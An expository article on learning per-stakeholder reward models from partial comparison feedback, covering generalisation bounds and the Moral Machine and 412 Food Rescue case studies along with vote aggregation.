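# Learning each stakeholder's reward model from partial feedback, and what generalisation bounds guarantee

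## Reward models, partial feedback and generalisation bounds

A reward model is a learned function that scores how desirable a result is to a particular person or organisation. Engineers train one when they cannot write down in advance what people want but can ask people to judge examples. The best-known use is training chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators pick the better of two replies to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to many such picks, then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. Reward models can also be used in systems that recommend decisions, such as who gets a loan or which patient gets a treatment, where one choice affects several parties who want different things.

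The feedback is partial because nobody can judge every possible case. People rate or compare some of the possibilities, and the reward model predicts scores for the rest. A generalisation bound gives an upper limit, which holds with high probability, on the model's average error over new cases that arise in the same way as the ones people judged.

### A separate model for each stakeholder

*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) formulates the problem for several stakeholders. It defines a stakeholder as any real or symbolic entity that the system's decisions influence, such as the bank, the applicant and the regulator in a loan decision. Each stakeholder $i$ has a target reward $R_i(x,a,o)$, a number between 0 and 1 for how desirable it is that the system takes action $a$ in context $x$ and outcome $o$ follows. A learned function $q_i$ approximates $R_i$. The system combines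 each $q_i$ with a forecast of outcomes to compute every action's expected score for each stakeholder, then applies a separate rule to choose one action.

A single reward model trained on everyone's ratings can hide disagreement between parties. Suppose one party scores option A at 0.9 and option B at 0.1, and another scores them the other way round. A model fitted to the pooled ratings gives both options about 0.5, as it would if neither party had a preference. The pooled scores therefore lack the information that a rule for handling conflict needs. A maximin rule, for instance, needs a score for each party because it picks the action that leaves the worst-off party as well off as possible.

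The price is data. Each party's answers train only that party's model, so three parties who answer 50 questions each yield three models with 50 answers apiece, not one model with 150. Meanwhile the space to cover is large. Twenty actions and thirty outcomes already make 600 action–outcome pairs, in every context. Vineis and colleagues acknowledge that stakeholders will often judge only a small sample of these, and they assume that each model nonetheless satisfies

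$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,a,o)\sim\mathcal{G}}\big[\,|q_i(x,a,o)-R_i(x,a,o)|\,\big]\le \epsilon_i .$$

The left-hand side is the expected error, or the average gap between the reward model and the target reward over $\mathcal{G}$, the distribution that produced the training cases. They assume this inequality rather than prove it. They say $\epsilon_i$ depends on the sample size, how well the sample covers the domain, and the model's capacity. Statistical learning theory can be used to quantify it.

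### Ratings and comparisons as data

Each row of rating data pairs a description of a case with a number. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the example of six coffees, each described by its acidity, caffeine content, price, aftertaste, roast and origin, and each marked out of ten by a taster. The task is to predict the mark for a seventh coffee that nobody has tasted. This requires a loss, a number that measures how bad a wrong prediction is. Squared error suits ratings because guessing 4 for a coffee marked 8 should be penalised more than guessing 7.

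A row of comparison data holds a context, two options and a record of which one the person preferred. An option can be long, as in *LEASE*, where Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) work with simulated robots. Each option there is a stretch of movement, given as a sequence of states and actions, and a label of 0 or 1 records which stretch a person preferred. They note that real applications may have fewer than a hundred such labels.

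Comparisons contain no scores, so something must connect choices to rewards. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state as

$$P(a_1 \succ a_0 \mid x)=\sigma\big(R(x,a_1)-R(x,a_0)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The probability that a person prefers $a_1$ to $a_0$ is a logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. To train the model, engineers choose the function $r$ that minimises the log loss, averaged over all comparisons:

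$$\ell=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,a_{\text{preferred}})-r(x,a_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

The loss on a row is 0.31 if the model gave the person's actual choice a probability of 73%, and 1.31 if it gave that choice 27%. The loss grows without limit as this probability approaches zero.

The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, and comparisons alone cannot establish a common zero point for two stakeholders. Using the formula also means assuming that someone who usually prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C. If a person instead usually prefers C to A, no reward function fits all three preferences, however many comparisons the person makes.

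### Approximation error and estimation error

A learning algorithm searches within a class of functions $\mathcal{H}$: all linear scoring rules, say, or all neural networks of a given shape. Write $L(h)$ for the expected error of a function $h$, $h^*$ for the best function in the class and $\hat h$ for the one that the algorithm picks from the data. Then

$$L(\hat h)=\underbrace{L(h^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{L(\hat h)-L(h^*)}_{\text{estimation error}} .$$

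Approximation error is the error that remains even with the best rule in the class. If a taster likes mid-priced coffee best and the class contains only rules in which the score steadily rises or falls with price, every rule in it is wrong, and more tastings will not help. Estimation error arises because the sample is limited. Many rules are compatible with the scores of six coffees, and the one that fits them best may predict the seventh score poorly.

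*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) describes the standard view that a larger function class can only lower the approximation error but may raise the estimation error, because the best member becomes harder to find with limited data. Researchers on reward models make different assumptions about the approximation error. Liu and colleagues assume it is small for their robots, with some function in the class coming close to the true reward whatever the distribution of cases. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the human's true reward lies outside the class in general. This seems the safer assumption for people's judgements, and it means that the best function in the class depends on which cases count, since none is right everywhere.

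Vineis and colleagues call $\epsilon_i$ the "expected approximation error", but their inequality bounds the total error, including estimation error. More answers can therefore reduce $\epsilon_i$, unlike approximation error in the textbook sense. Some writers also equate approximation and estimation error with bias and variance, as *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) does, but *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) objects that the two pairs are similar but not the same quantities.

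The loss has one more component when it compares the model with people's raw answers instead of with the target reward. Two tasters may give the same coffee different marks, and no function of the coffee's features can match both. The Bayes risk, which is the lowest loss any function could reach, is then above zero, and both kinds of error add to it.

### The bound for a finite class

Suppose somebody fixes a single model before seeing any answers, then tests it on $n$ independent cases, each with a loss between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that the average loss on the sample differs from the true average loss by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. The same calculation applies to estimating the bias of a coin from $n$ flips.

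This argument fails for a learned model, because the algorithm picks the model that performs best on the same answers that are then used to evaluate it. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) give an extreme example. The task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an odd or an even date, and the model class contains every possible assignment of "odd" and "even" to IDs. With 100 students and a sample of 50, some assignment fits the sample perfectly. Its error over all the students is still at least a quarter on average, because it can only guess about those outside the sample, who make up at least half. A reward model learned from partial feedback has the same problem whenever its model class is rich enough to memorise the answers.

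The remedy is to demand that the sample average be close to the true average for every candidate at once. The chance that at least one of $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidates misleads is at most the sum of their separate chances, $2|\mathcal{H}|e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Set that equal to $\delta$ and solve for $\epsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in the class then satisfies

$$|L(h)-\hat L(h)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)}{2n}} ,$$

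where $L$ is now the expected loss and $\hat L$ the average loss on the sample. The symbol $n$ stands for the number of independent answers, $|\mathcal{H}|$ for the number of candidate models and $\delta$ for the accepted risk that the sample was misleading. That risk belongs to the draw of the sample: if the whole exercise of collecting answers were repeated many times, the inequality would fail in at most a share $\delta$ of the repetitions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reads $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ as the cost of selecting one member of the class, a helpful way to think of it.

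With a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is about 0.42 for 50 answers and about 0.04 for 5,000. The table gives the values for other classes at the same $\delta$.

| Candidate models | 50 answers | 500 answers | 5,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 1 million | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 1 trillion | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Suppose the loss is 1 when the model scores the rejected option higher and 0 otherwise, and the chosen model gets 10% of a stakeholder's 50 comparisons wrong. The bound then allows a true error rate of up to 52%, no better than tossing a coin. With 5,000 comparisons and the same error rate on them, the bound falls to 14%. Adding candidate models loosens the bound slowly. Going from a million models to a trillion raises the 50-answer figure from 0.42 to 0.56, whereas halving any entry takes four times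 as many answers. Covering several stakeholders at once also loosens the bound only slightly. For the inequality to hold for three of them together, each gets a third of $\delta$, and 0.42 becomes 0.43.

The estimation error is at most twice this bound. The chosen model's sample loss may be lower than its true loss by as much as the bound, and the sample loss of the best model in the class may be higher than its true loss by the same amount. So if the algorithm picks the model with the lowest sample loss, its true loss exceeds that of the best model by at most 0.08 with 5,000 answers and at most 0.84 with 50, where the maximum possible loss is 1.

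Bradley–Terry training needs an adjustment because its log loss is unbounded. Ackermann and colleagues point out that limiting the reward limits the loss. In the version of the bound in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, the bound scales with the width of the loss range. If rewards lie in an interval of width $B$, the log loss spans an interval of width exactly $B$, so the formula holds unchanged for rewards between 0 and 1. But the rewards of two options can then differ by at most 1, so the model can never give a choice a probability above 73%, even for a stakeholder who makes the same choice every time. Widening the interval to 5 raises that cap to over 99% but makes the bound five times as large, so $B$ controls the trade-off between approximation and estimation error.

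Two approaches can give a tighter bound. The first applies when some candidate fits every answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives that candidate a bound of $(\ln|\mathcal{H}|+\ln(1/\delta))/n$, which is about 0.003 for a million candidates and 5,000 answers. If people contradict themselves, no candidate can fit every answer, so this bound is unavailable. The second approach is to hold some answers back from training. If engineers train 20 versions of a model on one part of the data and use 50 held-out answers to choose among them, the bound only has to cover 20 candidates rather than a million, and it comes to 0.26. This no longer holds if the test reuses the training answers. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) likewise warns that the single-model formula is not automatically valid when the same sample is used to fit and test the model.

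### Classes with infinitely many members

Most reward models have real-valued weights, so the class is infinite and $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ is useless. Theorists replace it with other measures of complexity. The covering number is the smallest number of functions needed for every member of the class to be close to at least one of them. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match random plus and minus signs on the sample. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the bound has the same form, the square root of complexity over $n$, whichever measure is used.

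These bounds are often too loose to be useful. For linear classifiers on $p$ features the VC dimension is $p+1$, and *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* uses a bound based on it that the paper describes as intentionally conservative in small samples. With ten features and $\delta=0.05$, the bound adds about 0.38 to the sample error at 5,000 answers. At 50 answers it adds about 2.5, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bounds are looser still for neural networks, because the complexity term grows with the number of weights. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* stresses that these are only upper limits, and that very large networks can generalise well even when the bounds guarantee nothing.

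A bound with $n$ in the denominator does not always shrink as $n$ grows. In *VRM*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive such a bound for a reward model that first infers how much each of several objectives matters for a given prompt. The bound's complexity term is a sum over all the training cases. If each case contributes a fixed amount $k$, the bound settles about $\sqrt{k/2}$ above the sample error as the data grows. Their claim that a large enough sample makes the bound tight therefore holds only if each case contributes little.

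### What the guarantee needs

The guarantee has three conditions: independent cases, the same distribution when the model is in use, and a target that the feedback itself defines.

The independence assumption is easy to violate. The coffee drinkers, for example, chose their six coffees by taste and by what the local shop had in stock. Comparisons can also overlap. An annotator's ranking of four replies to one prompt yields six pairs, but these are not independent, and counting them as six independent answers in $n$ makes the calculated bound smaller than the data justify.

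The second condition is that the model is used on cases from the same distribution as its training data. This is easy to miss, because the bound holds whatever that distribution is. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* explains why it can. Suppose the tasters never buy coffee that costs less than one euro. They learn nothing about cheap coffee, but they also run little risk of misjudging it, since they will go on not buying it. Rare cases add little to the average error. The guarantee no longer applies when the distribution changes, as when a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* is used on Twitter, an example from *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. Reward models are especially exposed to this problem because they steer a system towards options that score well, and those may be options that nobody has judged. Ackermann and colleagues show that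 for a chatbot in training this mismatch can persist even with unlimited feedback of the original kind.

A generalisation bound limits the error in predicting whatever process produced the answers. UltraFeedback, the dataset on which Liu and colleagues tested *VRM*, has ratings from GPT-4, so a bound for a model trained on it limits the error in predicting GPT-4's ratings. Liu and colleagues had too few human labels for their robots, so they used a first reward model to label extra comparisons and counted these towards $n$. Their bound therefore has a separate term for wrong labels, which adding more machine-labelled data does not remove. When people give the answers, the gap between those answers and what they actually prefer is harder to see. Vineis and colleagues assume that the feedback reflects genuine preferences, which none of the theorems above establishes. This assumption lets them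 treat the learned models as faithful to each party's "true priorities", and they place the relation between revealed and latent preferences outside the scope of their paper.

To interpret a bound on a reward model's error, a reader therefore needs to know which cases and which people it averages over, and what target it measures error against. An average error of 0.04 allows an error of 1 on one case in 25, and a system that optimises for high scores may select that case. If the model's error is 0.02 for 95 people in a hundred and 0.5 for the other five, the mean is only 0.044. The target could be the answers people gave, the reward function that a model such as Bradley–Terry infers from those answers, or what people care about in the decision.

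## Food donations and driverless cars: learning a person's rule from a few dozen comparisons

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and their collaborators built two systems that learn a separate reward model for each person and then combine the models into one decision. The first chooses whom a driverless car should spare when a crash is unavoidable. The second chooses which organisation should receive a donation of surplus food. In both, each person's model is a linear rule, which multiplies each feature of an option by a weight and adds up the results. Each person made about 14 comparisons for the car system and between 40 and about 150 for the food system.

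### The Moral Machine voters

Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups it should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 of these choices from 1,303,778 people. The paper describes each alternative with 23 numbers. Twenty each count one type of character, such as pregnant women, male athletes or dogs. The other three record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are.

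Each voter's model is a random-utility model. It assumes that when a voter looks at an alternative with features $x$, its utility to that voter is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $\beta^\top x$ and variance ½, where $\beta$ is the voter's list of 23 weights. The voter picks whichever alternative gets the higher draw, so

$$P(x \succ z)=\Phi\big(\beta^\top (x-z)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the Thurstone–Mosteller model. It differs from the Bradley–Terry model only in the shape of the curve: a difference of 1 gives a probability of 84% instead of 73%. As with Bradley–Terry, training minimises the log loss. The problem has no false local optima, which made it practical to fit 1.3 million separate models. A car with failing brakes has no time to consult them all, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the weights in advance into a single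 list, and the system picks the option that scores highest on it.

They doubted that 14 comparisons are enough to learn accurate voter models, and simple arithmetic supports this doubt. A rule with 23 weights can reproduce any pattern of 14 answers, as long as no comparison is a linear combination of the others. (There are effectively 22 weights, because the total number of victims is the sum of the character counts.) The model would therefore fit a voter who answered by tossing a coin just as well as one with firm principles. A perfect fit also leaves the size of the weights undetermined, because multiplying them all by ten makes the recorded answers even more probable.

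The accuracy figures that Noothigattu and colleagues report for the Moral Machine data, 98.2% with two alternatives and 95.1% with ten, do not address this doubt because they take each voter's model as given. They measure how often the averaged weights pick the same winner as a vote among the separate models. The team's evidence on learning comes from 20 simulated voters whose true weights were known. The team generated comparisons for each voter, learned the voter's weights, and checked whether a vote among the learned models picked the same winner out of five options as a vote among the true ones.

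| Features ($d$) | Comparisons per voter ($n$) | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | Wrong winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0.58 | 15.7% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.32 | 7.6% |
| 20 | 30 | 0.82 | 25.4% |
| 20 | 100 | 0.45 | 11.8% |

The third column, $\sqrt{d/n}$, is the VC bound for a linear rule without its constants and logarithms. It tracks the simulated errors well, with the share of wrong winners between 24% and 31% of $\sqrt{d/n}$ in every row. These errors are all estimation error, because the simulated voters have linear preferences. For the Moral Machine voters, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 1.3, well above any value in the table. Later researchers improved predictions on the same data by sharing information between the voters' models. The food project instead asked each person for more answers.

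### The food rescue models

412 Food Rescue is a non-profit organisation in Pittsburgh. When a shop has food that is about to expire, a dispatcher chooses a recipient, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher handles more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the recipients ended up with 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 23 participants to design an algorithm that would recommend recipients. The participants were three members of staff, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Staff at the recipient organisations stood in for the people who eat the food, who did not take part.

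The models use eight features that had come up often in earlier interviews:

- travel time between donor and recipient
- number of clients the recipient serves
- access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood
- median income there
- poverty rate there
- weeks since the recipient's last donation
- number of donations it received in the last three months
- type of food, common (bread and produce) or uncommon (meat, dairy, prepared meals)

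In the first session, each participant saw 40 to 50 randomly generated pairs of recipients and chose which should get the donation. Lee and colleagues fitted the same kind of linear Thurstone–Mosteller model to the answers. They interpret the utility as the participant's opinion of what benefits society, rather than as personal gain.

In the second session, participants wrote their own rule by giving points to each factor. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models. Before the third session they answered 50 new comparisons, which Lee and colleagues used to test both the written rule and the learned model. Participants then compared the two under the labels "Model X" and "Model Y". They saw graphs of the weights and went through every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's answer. They found out which model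 was which only after choosing one.

### Accuracy and the participants' own verdict

In an updated version of their paper, Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the food project, write that many participants answered up to 100 comparisons and that the resulting models predict choices with roughly 90% accuracy. The results in *WeBuildAI* are less uniform. For the 14 participants who completed the test, the learned model's accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%, with a mean of 83%, and reached 90% for seven of them. The handwritten rules averaged 78%, and the learned model did better for ten participants, equally well for one and worse for three.

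Each of these figures is based on 50 answers. The models were final before the test began, so the bound for a single candidate applies, and it is 0.19 at 50 answers. A measured accuracy of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy of 71%. Everyone answered the same 50 pairs, so averaging over participants reduces this uncertainty less than it would if each person had answered different pairs. If the pairs happened to be easy, they were probably easy for many participants.

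Ten of the 15 participants who finished the study chose the learned model as the better representation of their beliefs. Four of the other five said that their own rule weighed the factors better and that the learned model contained things they disagreed with, such as a weight that kept rising with the size of the organisation. The fifth, who directed a shelter and food pantry, kept his own rule even though it matched 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%, because he did not trust his answers to individual cases and thought that policy should follow from principles.

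One member of staff had the opposite reaction. Her handwritten rule favoured poor neighbourhoods, but the comparisons made her think about daily operations, and the model learned from them gave more weight to travel time. She found the handwritten rule appealing as an ideal but chose the learned model because it matched what she considered most important in practice. The two methods had produced different target rewards for the same person.

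The comparison also somewhat favours the learned models. Many participants had retrained their models after writing their rules, so the models reflected more recent thinking. The test used the same kind of question that the models were trained on.

### Eight weights or thirty-six

A linear rule on eight features has eight weights, and there are reasonable preferences it cannot express. Take a participant who cares about poverty only when the recipients have had no donation for a month. Organisation A serves a neighbourhood with 40% poverty and is 20 minutes away. Organisation B serves one with 10% poverty and is 10 minutes away. If both received food last week, she picks B because it is closer. If both have waited six weeks, she picks A. Under a linear rule, A's score minus B's is

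$$30\,\beta_{\text{poverty}}+10\,\beta_{\text{time}}$$

in both situations, because A and B have waited equally long and the waiting time cancels. The rule must therefore make the same choice both times, and one of the two is wrong whatever the weights are. The handwritten rules have the same limitation if they add up points factor by factor.

Adding a new feature, poverty multiplied by weeks waited, solves the problem. Suppose the rule subtracts 1 point per minute of travel and adds 0.08 points per percentage point of poverty per week waited, and that poverty has no other effect. After $w$ weeks, A's score minus B's is $2.4w-10$, which becomes positive after a little over four weeks. This is still an approximation, because the switch comes at a different week for pairs with a different poverty gap.

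An engineer who does not know which combination of features matters might add the product of every pair. Eight features form 28 pairs, so the rule now has 36 weights. The table shows how this choice affects the scale of the estimation error, $\sqrt{d/n}$, and includes two other extensions that Lee and colleagues tried.

| Rule on eight features | Weights | 50 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
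| Linear | 8 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Linear plus squares | 16 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Linear plus products of pairs | 36 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| All terms up to degree four | 494 | 3.14 | 2.22 |

These numbers are not error rates, but they can be used to compare rules. A rule with 36 weights needs 225 answers to reach the 0.40 that a linear rule reaches with 50. If the estimation error is a quarter of the scale, which is close to what the simulations of driverless-car voters showed, the 28 extra weights add about 11 percentage points of estimation error at 50 answers and 8 at 100. The extra weights are worth having only if they lower the approximation error by more than that. They won't for a participant whose preferences are nearly linear, but they might for the one who considers poverty only after a month.

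Lee and colleagues found that a simple linear rule was usually the most accurate. Several participants favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones, which a linear rule cannot represent. Adding squared terms captured this preference but slightly lowered overall accuracy on held-out answers. When they added products and powers up to degree four, accuracy fell with every increase in degree. Neither decision trees, which overfitted badly, nor a single-layer neural network beat the linear random-utility model.

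One increase in capacity did improve accuracy. Both recipients in a pair would get the same donation, so the type of food cancels out of a linear rule, just as the waiting time did above. For participants who cared about the type, Lee and colleagues trained two models, one for common donations and one for uncommon ones. Accuracy rose overall, even though each model had only about half the answers to learn from. The extra weights represented a distinction that these participants made, whereas most of the products of pairs probably did not.

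### From generated pairs to dispatch decisions

The 50 fresh comparisons measure how well a model predicts a participant's answers to randomly generated pairs, but to help a dispatcher, the system has to find the best few of the 380 eligible recipients in the database. In a random pair one recipient is often clearly needier or closer, while the recipients at the top of a long list tend to be nearly equal. Accuracy is probably lower there, since a small error in the weights can reverse the order. The simulated voters show a similar effect on a small scale. With 30 comparisons each, their learned models picked the right winner 88.8% of the time among three options and 84.3% among five.

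Real decisions also depend on facts outside the eight features. One staff member gave the example of a recipient who loves peaches and makes pies with them. A model could not learn this from any amount of data on the eight features. Partly for this reason, participants were glad that the system shows its top twelve recommendations to a human dispatcher, who makes the final choice.

Lee and colleagues had not yet deployed the system, but they tested it by replaying 1,760 donations from March to August 2018. On the Gini index, which measures inequality from 0 to 100, the algorithm's allocation scored 42 and the human dispatchers' scored 68. With the algorithm, the median poverty rate in the recipients' neighbourhoods rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These results are good by the organisation's own aims, but they are weaker evidence about the individual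 models, because the replay did not check whether each participant would have chosen the same recipient.

### When voting cancels errors

For every donation, each participant's model ranks the eligible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda rule. With $m$ recipients, the one ranked first in a ranking gets $m-1$ points, the second gets $m-2$, and so on down to zero. If one model ranks three recipients $a, b, c$ and another ranks them $b, c, a$, then $b$ wins with 3 points, against 2 for $a$ and 1 for $c$. Participants thought some groups should have more influence than others, and on average gave 46% of the vote to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

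Lee and colleagues chose this rule partly because it tolerates noisy estimates of people's preferences. Averaged scores give the simplest illustration of why combining models helps. If the error in person $i$'s score for an option is $b+e_i$, where $b$ is shared by all the models and the person-specific errors $e_i$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then the average over $N$ people has an error of $b$ plus a random part with variance $\sigma^2/N$. In simulations by Noothigattu and colleagues, doubling the number of voters from 20 to 40 raised the share of correct winners from 84.3% to 89.3%, with 30 comparisons per voter. They believe that much of the noise from hasty or poorly informed answers on the Moral Machine website disappears in the same way.

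The shared error $b$ remains however many people take part. The food project had several possible sources of it. If many participants prefer medium-sized organisations and every model is linear, their models all get this preference wrong in the same way. The models also all lack the same features. If comparisons draw people's attention to practical matters such as travel time, as they did for one member of staff, many participants' answers may shift in the same direction.

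Unequal votes also make the models' errors cancel less. Three staff models share 46% of the vote, about 15% each, while each donor's model has less than 2%. If the errors specific to each model are independent and equally large, they cancel only about as well across the 23 weighted models as they would across 12 models with equal votes.

Averaging can improve the group's decision without improving anyone's model. One volunteer's learned model matched only 56% of her answers, little better than a coin toss, and averaging it with the other 22 models doesn't make it more accurate. This matters if a system uses the separate scores in another way, such as a maximin rule, under which a single bad model can determine the choice.

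### Combining rules that disagree

Averaging can also remove genuine disagreement. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) study how to combine many people's weights into one linear rule for repeated use. They use the Moral Machine and 412 Food Rescue data again, along with data on kidney allocation. Suppose 60% of people have the weights $\beta$ and the other 40% have the opposite weights, $-\beta$. The average is $0.6\beta-0.4\beta=0.2\beta$, which ranks every set of options as the majority does, so the minority loses every comparison.

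Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, which treats each person's weights as a direction and picks the direction with the smallest average squared angle to all of them. In the example, it lies 72 degrees from the majority's direction and 108 degrees from the minority's. If the options are spread evenly in all directions, two rules at an angle of $\theta$ degrees order a random pair the same way with probability $1-\theta/180$, so the angular mean agrees with the majority on 60% of pairs and with the minority on 40%. They prove that, under this assumption, the share of pairs on which the angular mean agrees with a group is always at least the group's share of the population over the long run.

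The choice of method hardly matters on the original data. The angular mean and the ordinary average are 1.1 degrees apart for 412 Food Rescue and 0.03 degrees apart for the Moral Machine, because people's weights are fairly similar. The results differ more when Baharav and colleagues keep only the two features on which people differ most. In that version of the Moral Machine data, the ordinary average gives at least one voter only 0.4 times a proportional share of agreement, while the angular mean gives every voter at least 1.9 times that share.

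A proportional share is a modest requirement when every person counts as a separate group. The 412 Food Rescue data contain 19 people, so each is entitled to agree with the combined rule on only about 5% of pairs. On the original data, all the methods give everyone at least 11 times this share, which means the worst-served person agrees with the combined rule on about 58% of pairs, compared with 50% for a random ranking.

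The same data suggest that it was worth learning a separate model for each person. The average angle between two people's weights is 62 degrees, which corresponds to their models agreeing on about 66% of pairs. A participant's own model matched 83% of their test answers on average, so it probably predicted that participant better than a typical colleague's model would have. The comparison is rough because the generated pairs were not spread evenly in all directions and the angles come from learned weights.

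Baharav and colleagues assume that each person's weights are known, and call this a best case. They show that a small error in the combined rule does limited harm. If the rule's direction is off by 18 degrees, nobody loses more than 10 percentage points of agreement. They leave for future work how large that error would be if the weights were learned from 14 or 50 answers per person.

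## Comparisons that leave some options untested

The food-rescue participants judged randomly generated pairs, so their comparisons covered a wide range of recipients. In most comparison data, people compare a few common options many times and others once or never, yet a system may have to choose among all of them. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses what a linear reward model can learn from such data. It proves that the model's error shrinks at the usual rate when measured on the comparisons people made, but that a system which picks the option with the highest learned reward can still choose badly, however many answers it has.

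### Error on the comparisons people made

Suppose each option $a$ has a list of $d$ known features $\phi(a)$, and a stakeholder's target reward is $\beta^{*\top}\phi(a)$. In comparison $i$ the stakeholder chooses between $a_i$ and $b_i$. Under the Bradley–Terry model the answer depends only on the difference in reward, so it carries information about the weights only through the difference in features, $z_i=\phi(a_i)-\phi(b_i)$. Zhu and colleagues collect these differences in a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and use it to define a measure of length:

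$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top,\qquad \|u\|_\Sigma=\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}.$$

Applied to the error in the learned weights $\hat\beta$, this length has a simple meaning:

$$\|\hat\beta-\beta^*\|_\Sigma^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat\beta^\top z_i-\beta^{*\top}z_i\big)^2 .$$

The measure is the mean squared error in the predicted reward differences over the comparisons in the sample. Mathematicians call it a semi-norm because a nonzero vector can have length zero.

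The learned weights come from minimising the log loss, a method also called maximum likelihood because it makes the recorded answers as probable as possible. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\beta-\beta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le c\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

Here $c$ is an unspecified constant, $B$ is the maximum length allowed for the weight vector, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. If $\lambda$ is negligible, the error scales with $\sqrt{d/n}$, as it did for the driverless-car voters. The accepted risk $\delta$ has little effect on the bound. Cutting it from 5% to 0.5% is equivalent to adding between two and three features.

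The factor $\gamma$ matters more. It equals $1/(2+e^{-m}+e^{m})$, where $m$ is the largest reward difference the model allows. (The lemma as printed has half this difference in the exponent, but the proof uses the full one.) When one option is far better than the other, nearly everyone gives the same answer, so the answers reveal little about the size of the gap. The bound is proportional to $1/\gamma$, which is about 5 for $m=1$ and about 150 for $m=5$. Allowing for stronger preferences by raising $m$ from 1 to 5 therefore makes this bound about 30 times as large, compared with five times for the finite-class bound.

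Suppose no comparison tests a direction $u$, so that $u^\top z_i=0$ for every comparison $i$. Adding any multiple of $u$ to the weights leaves every predicted answer the same, so maximum likelihood cannot distinguish the old weights from the new ones. The bound does not rule out the change either, because its length in the semi-norm is zero. An untested direction matters when the options in the real decision differ along it. The type of food was untested in the food-rescue comparisons because it cancelled out, but this did not harm the linear models, since dispatchers also choose among recipients for a given donation.

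The term $\lambda I$ adds a little length in every direction, which makes the semi-norm a proper norm but supplies no information. Along an unprobed direction, the error bound never falls below $cB$, however large $n$ becomes, and the assumption that the weights have length at most $B$ already implied a limit of that order. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) still uses this kind of norm to measure error, for a learner whose features are themselves uncertain, and that uncertainty adds further error terms to the bound.

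### A single answer about C

Probing a direction only once is almost as bad as never probing it. Suppose a stakeholder compares A with B 999 times and C with B once. The true probability of beating B is 60% for A and 10% for C. On the Bradley–Terry scale, A's reward is therefore 0.4 higher than B's, and C's is 2.2 lower than B's. Each option has its own reward, and the model allows differences of up to 3.

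The 999 answers determine the gap in reward between A and B to within about 0.13. Only one answer involves C. C has a one in ten chance of winning that comparison, and if it does, maximum likelihood raises C's estimated reward as far as the model allows, to 3 above B's. C then ranks first, and a system that picks it gets 2.6 less reward than it would from A.

This mistake barely affects the average error. The estimate of C's reward relative to B's is wrong by 5.2, but only one comparison in a thousand is between B and C, so the mistake contributes $5.2/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.16, to the error in the semi-norm. If the stakeholder answers another 3,000 questions about A and B, this contribution halves to 0.08, as the bound guarantees, while the error in C's relative reward stays at 5.2. The rate of wrongly predicted answers is even less informative, because misranking C raises it by only 0.08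 percentage points on comparisons drawn like the sample.

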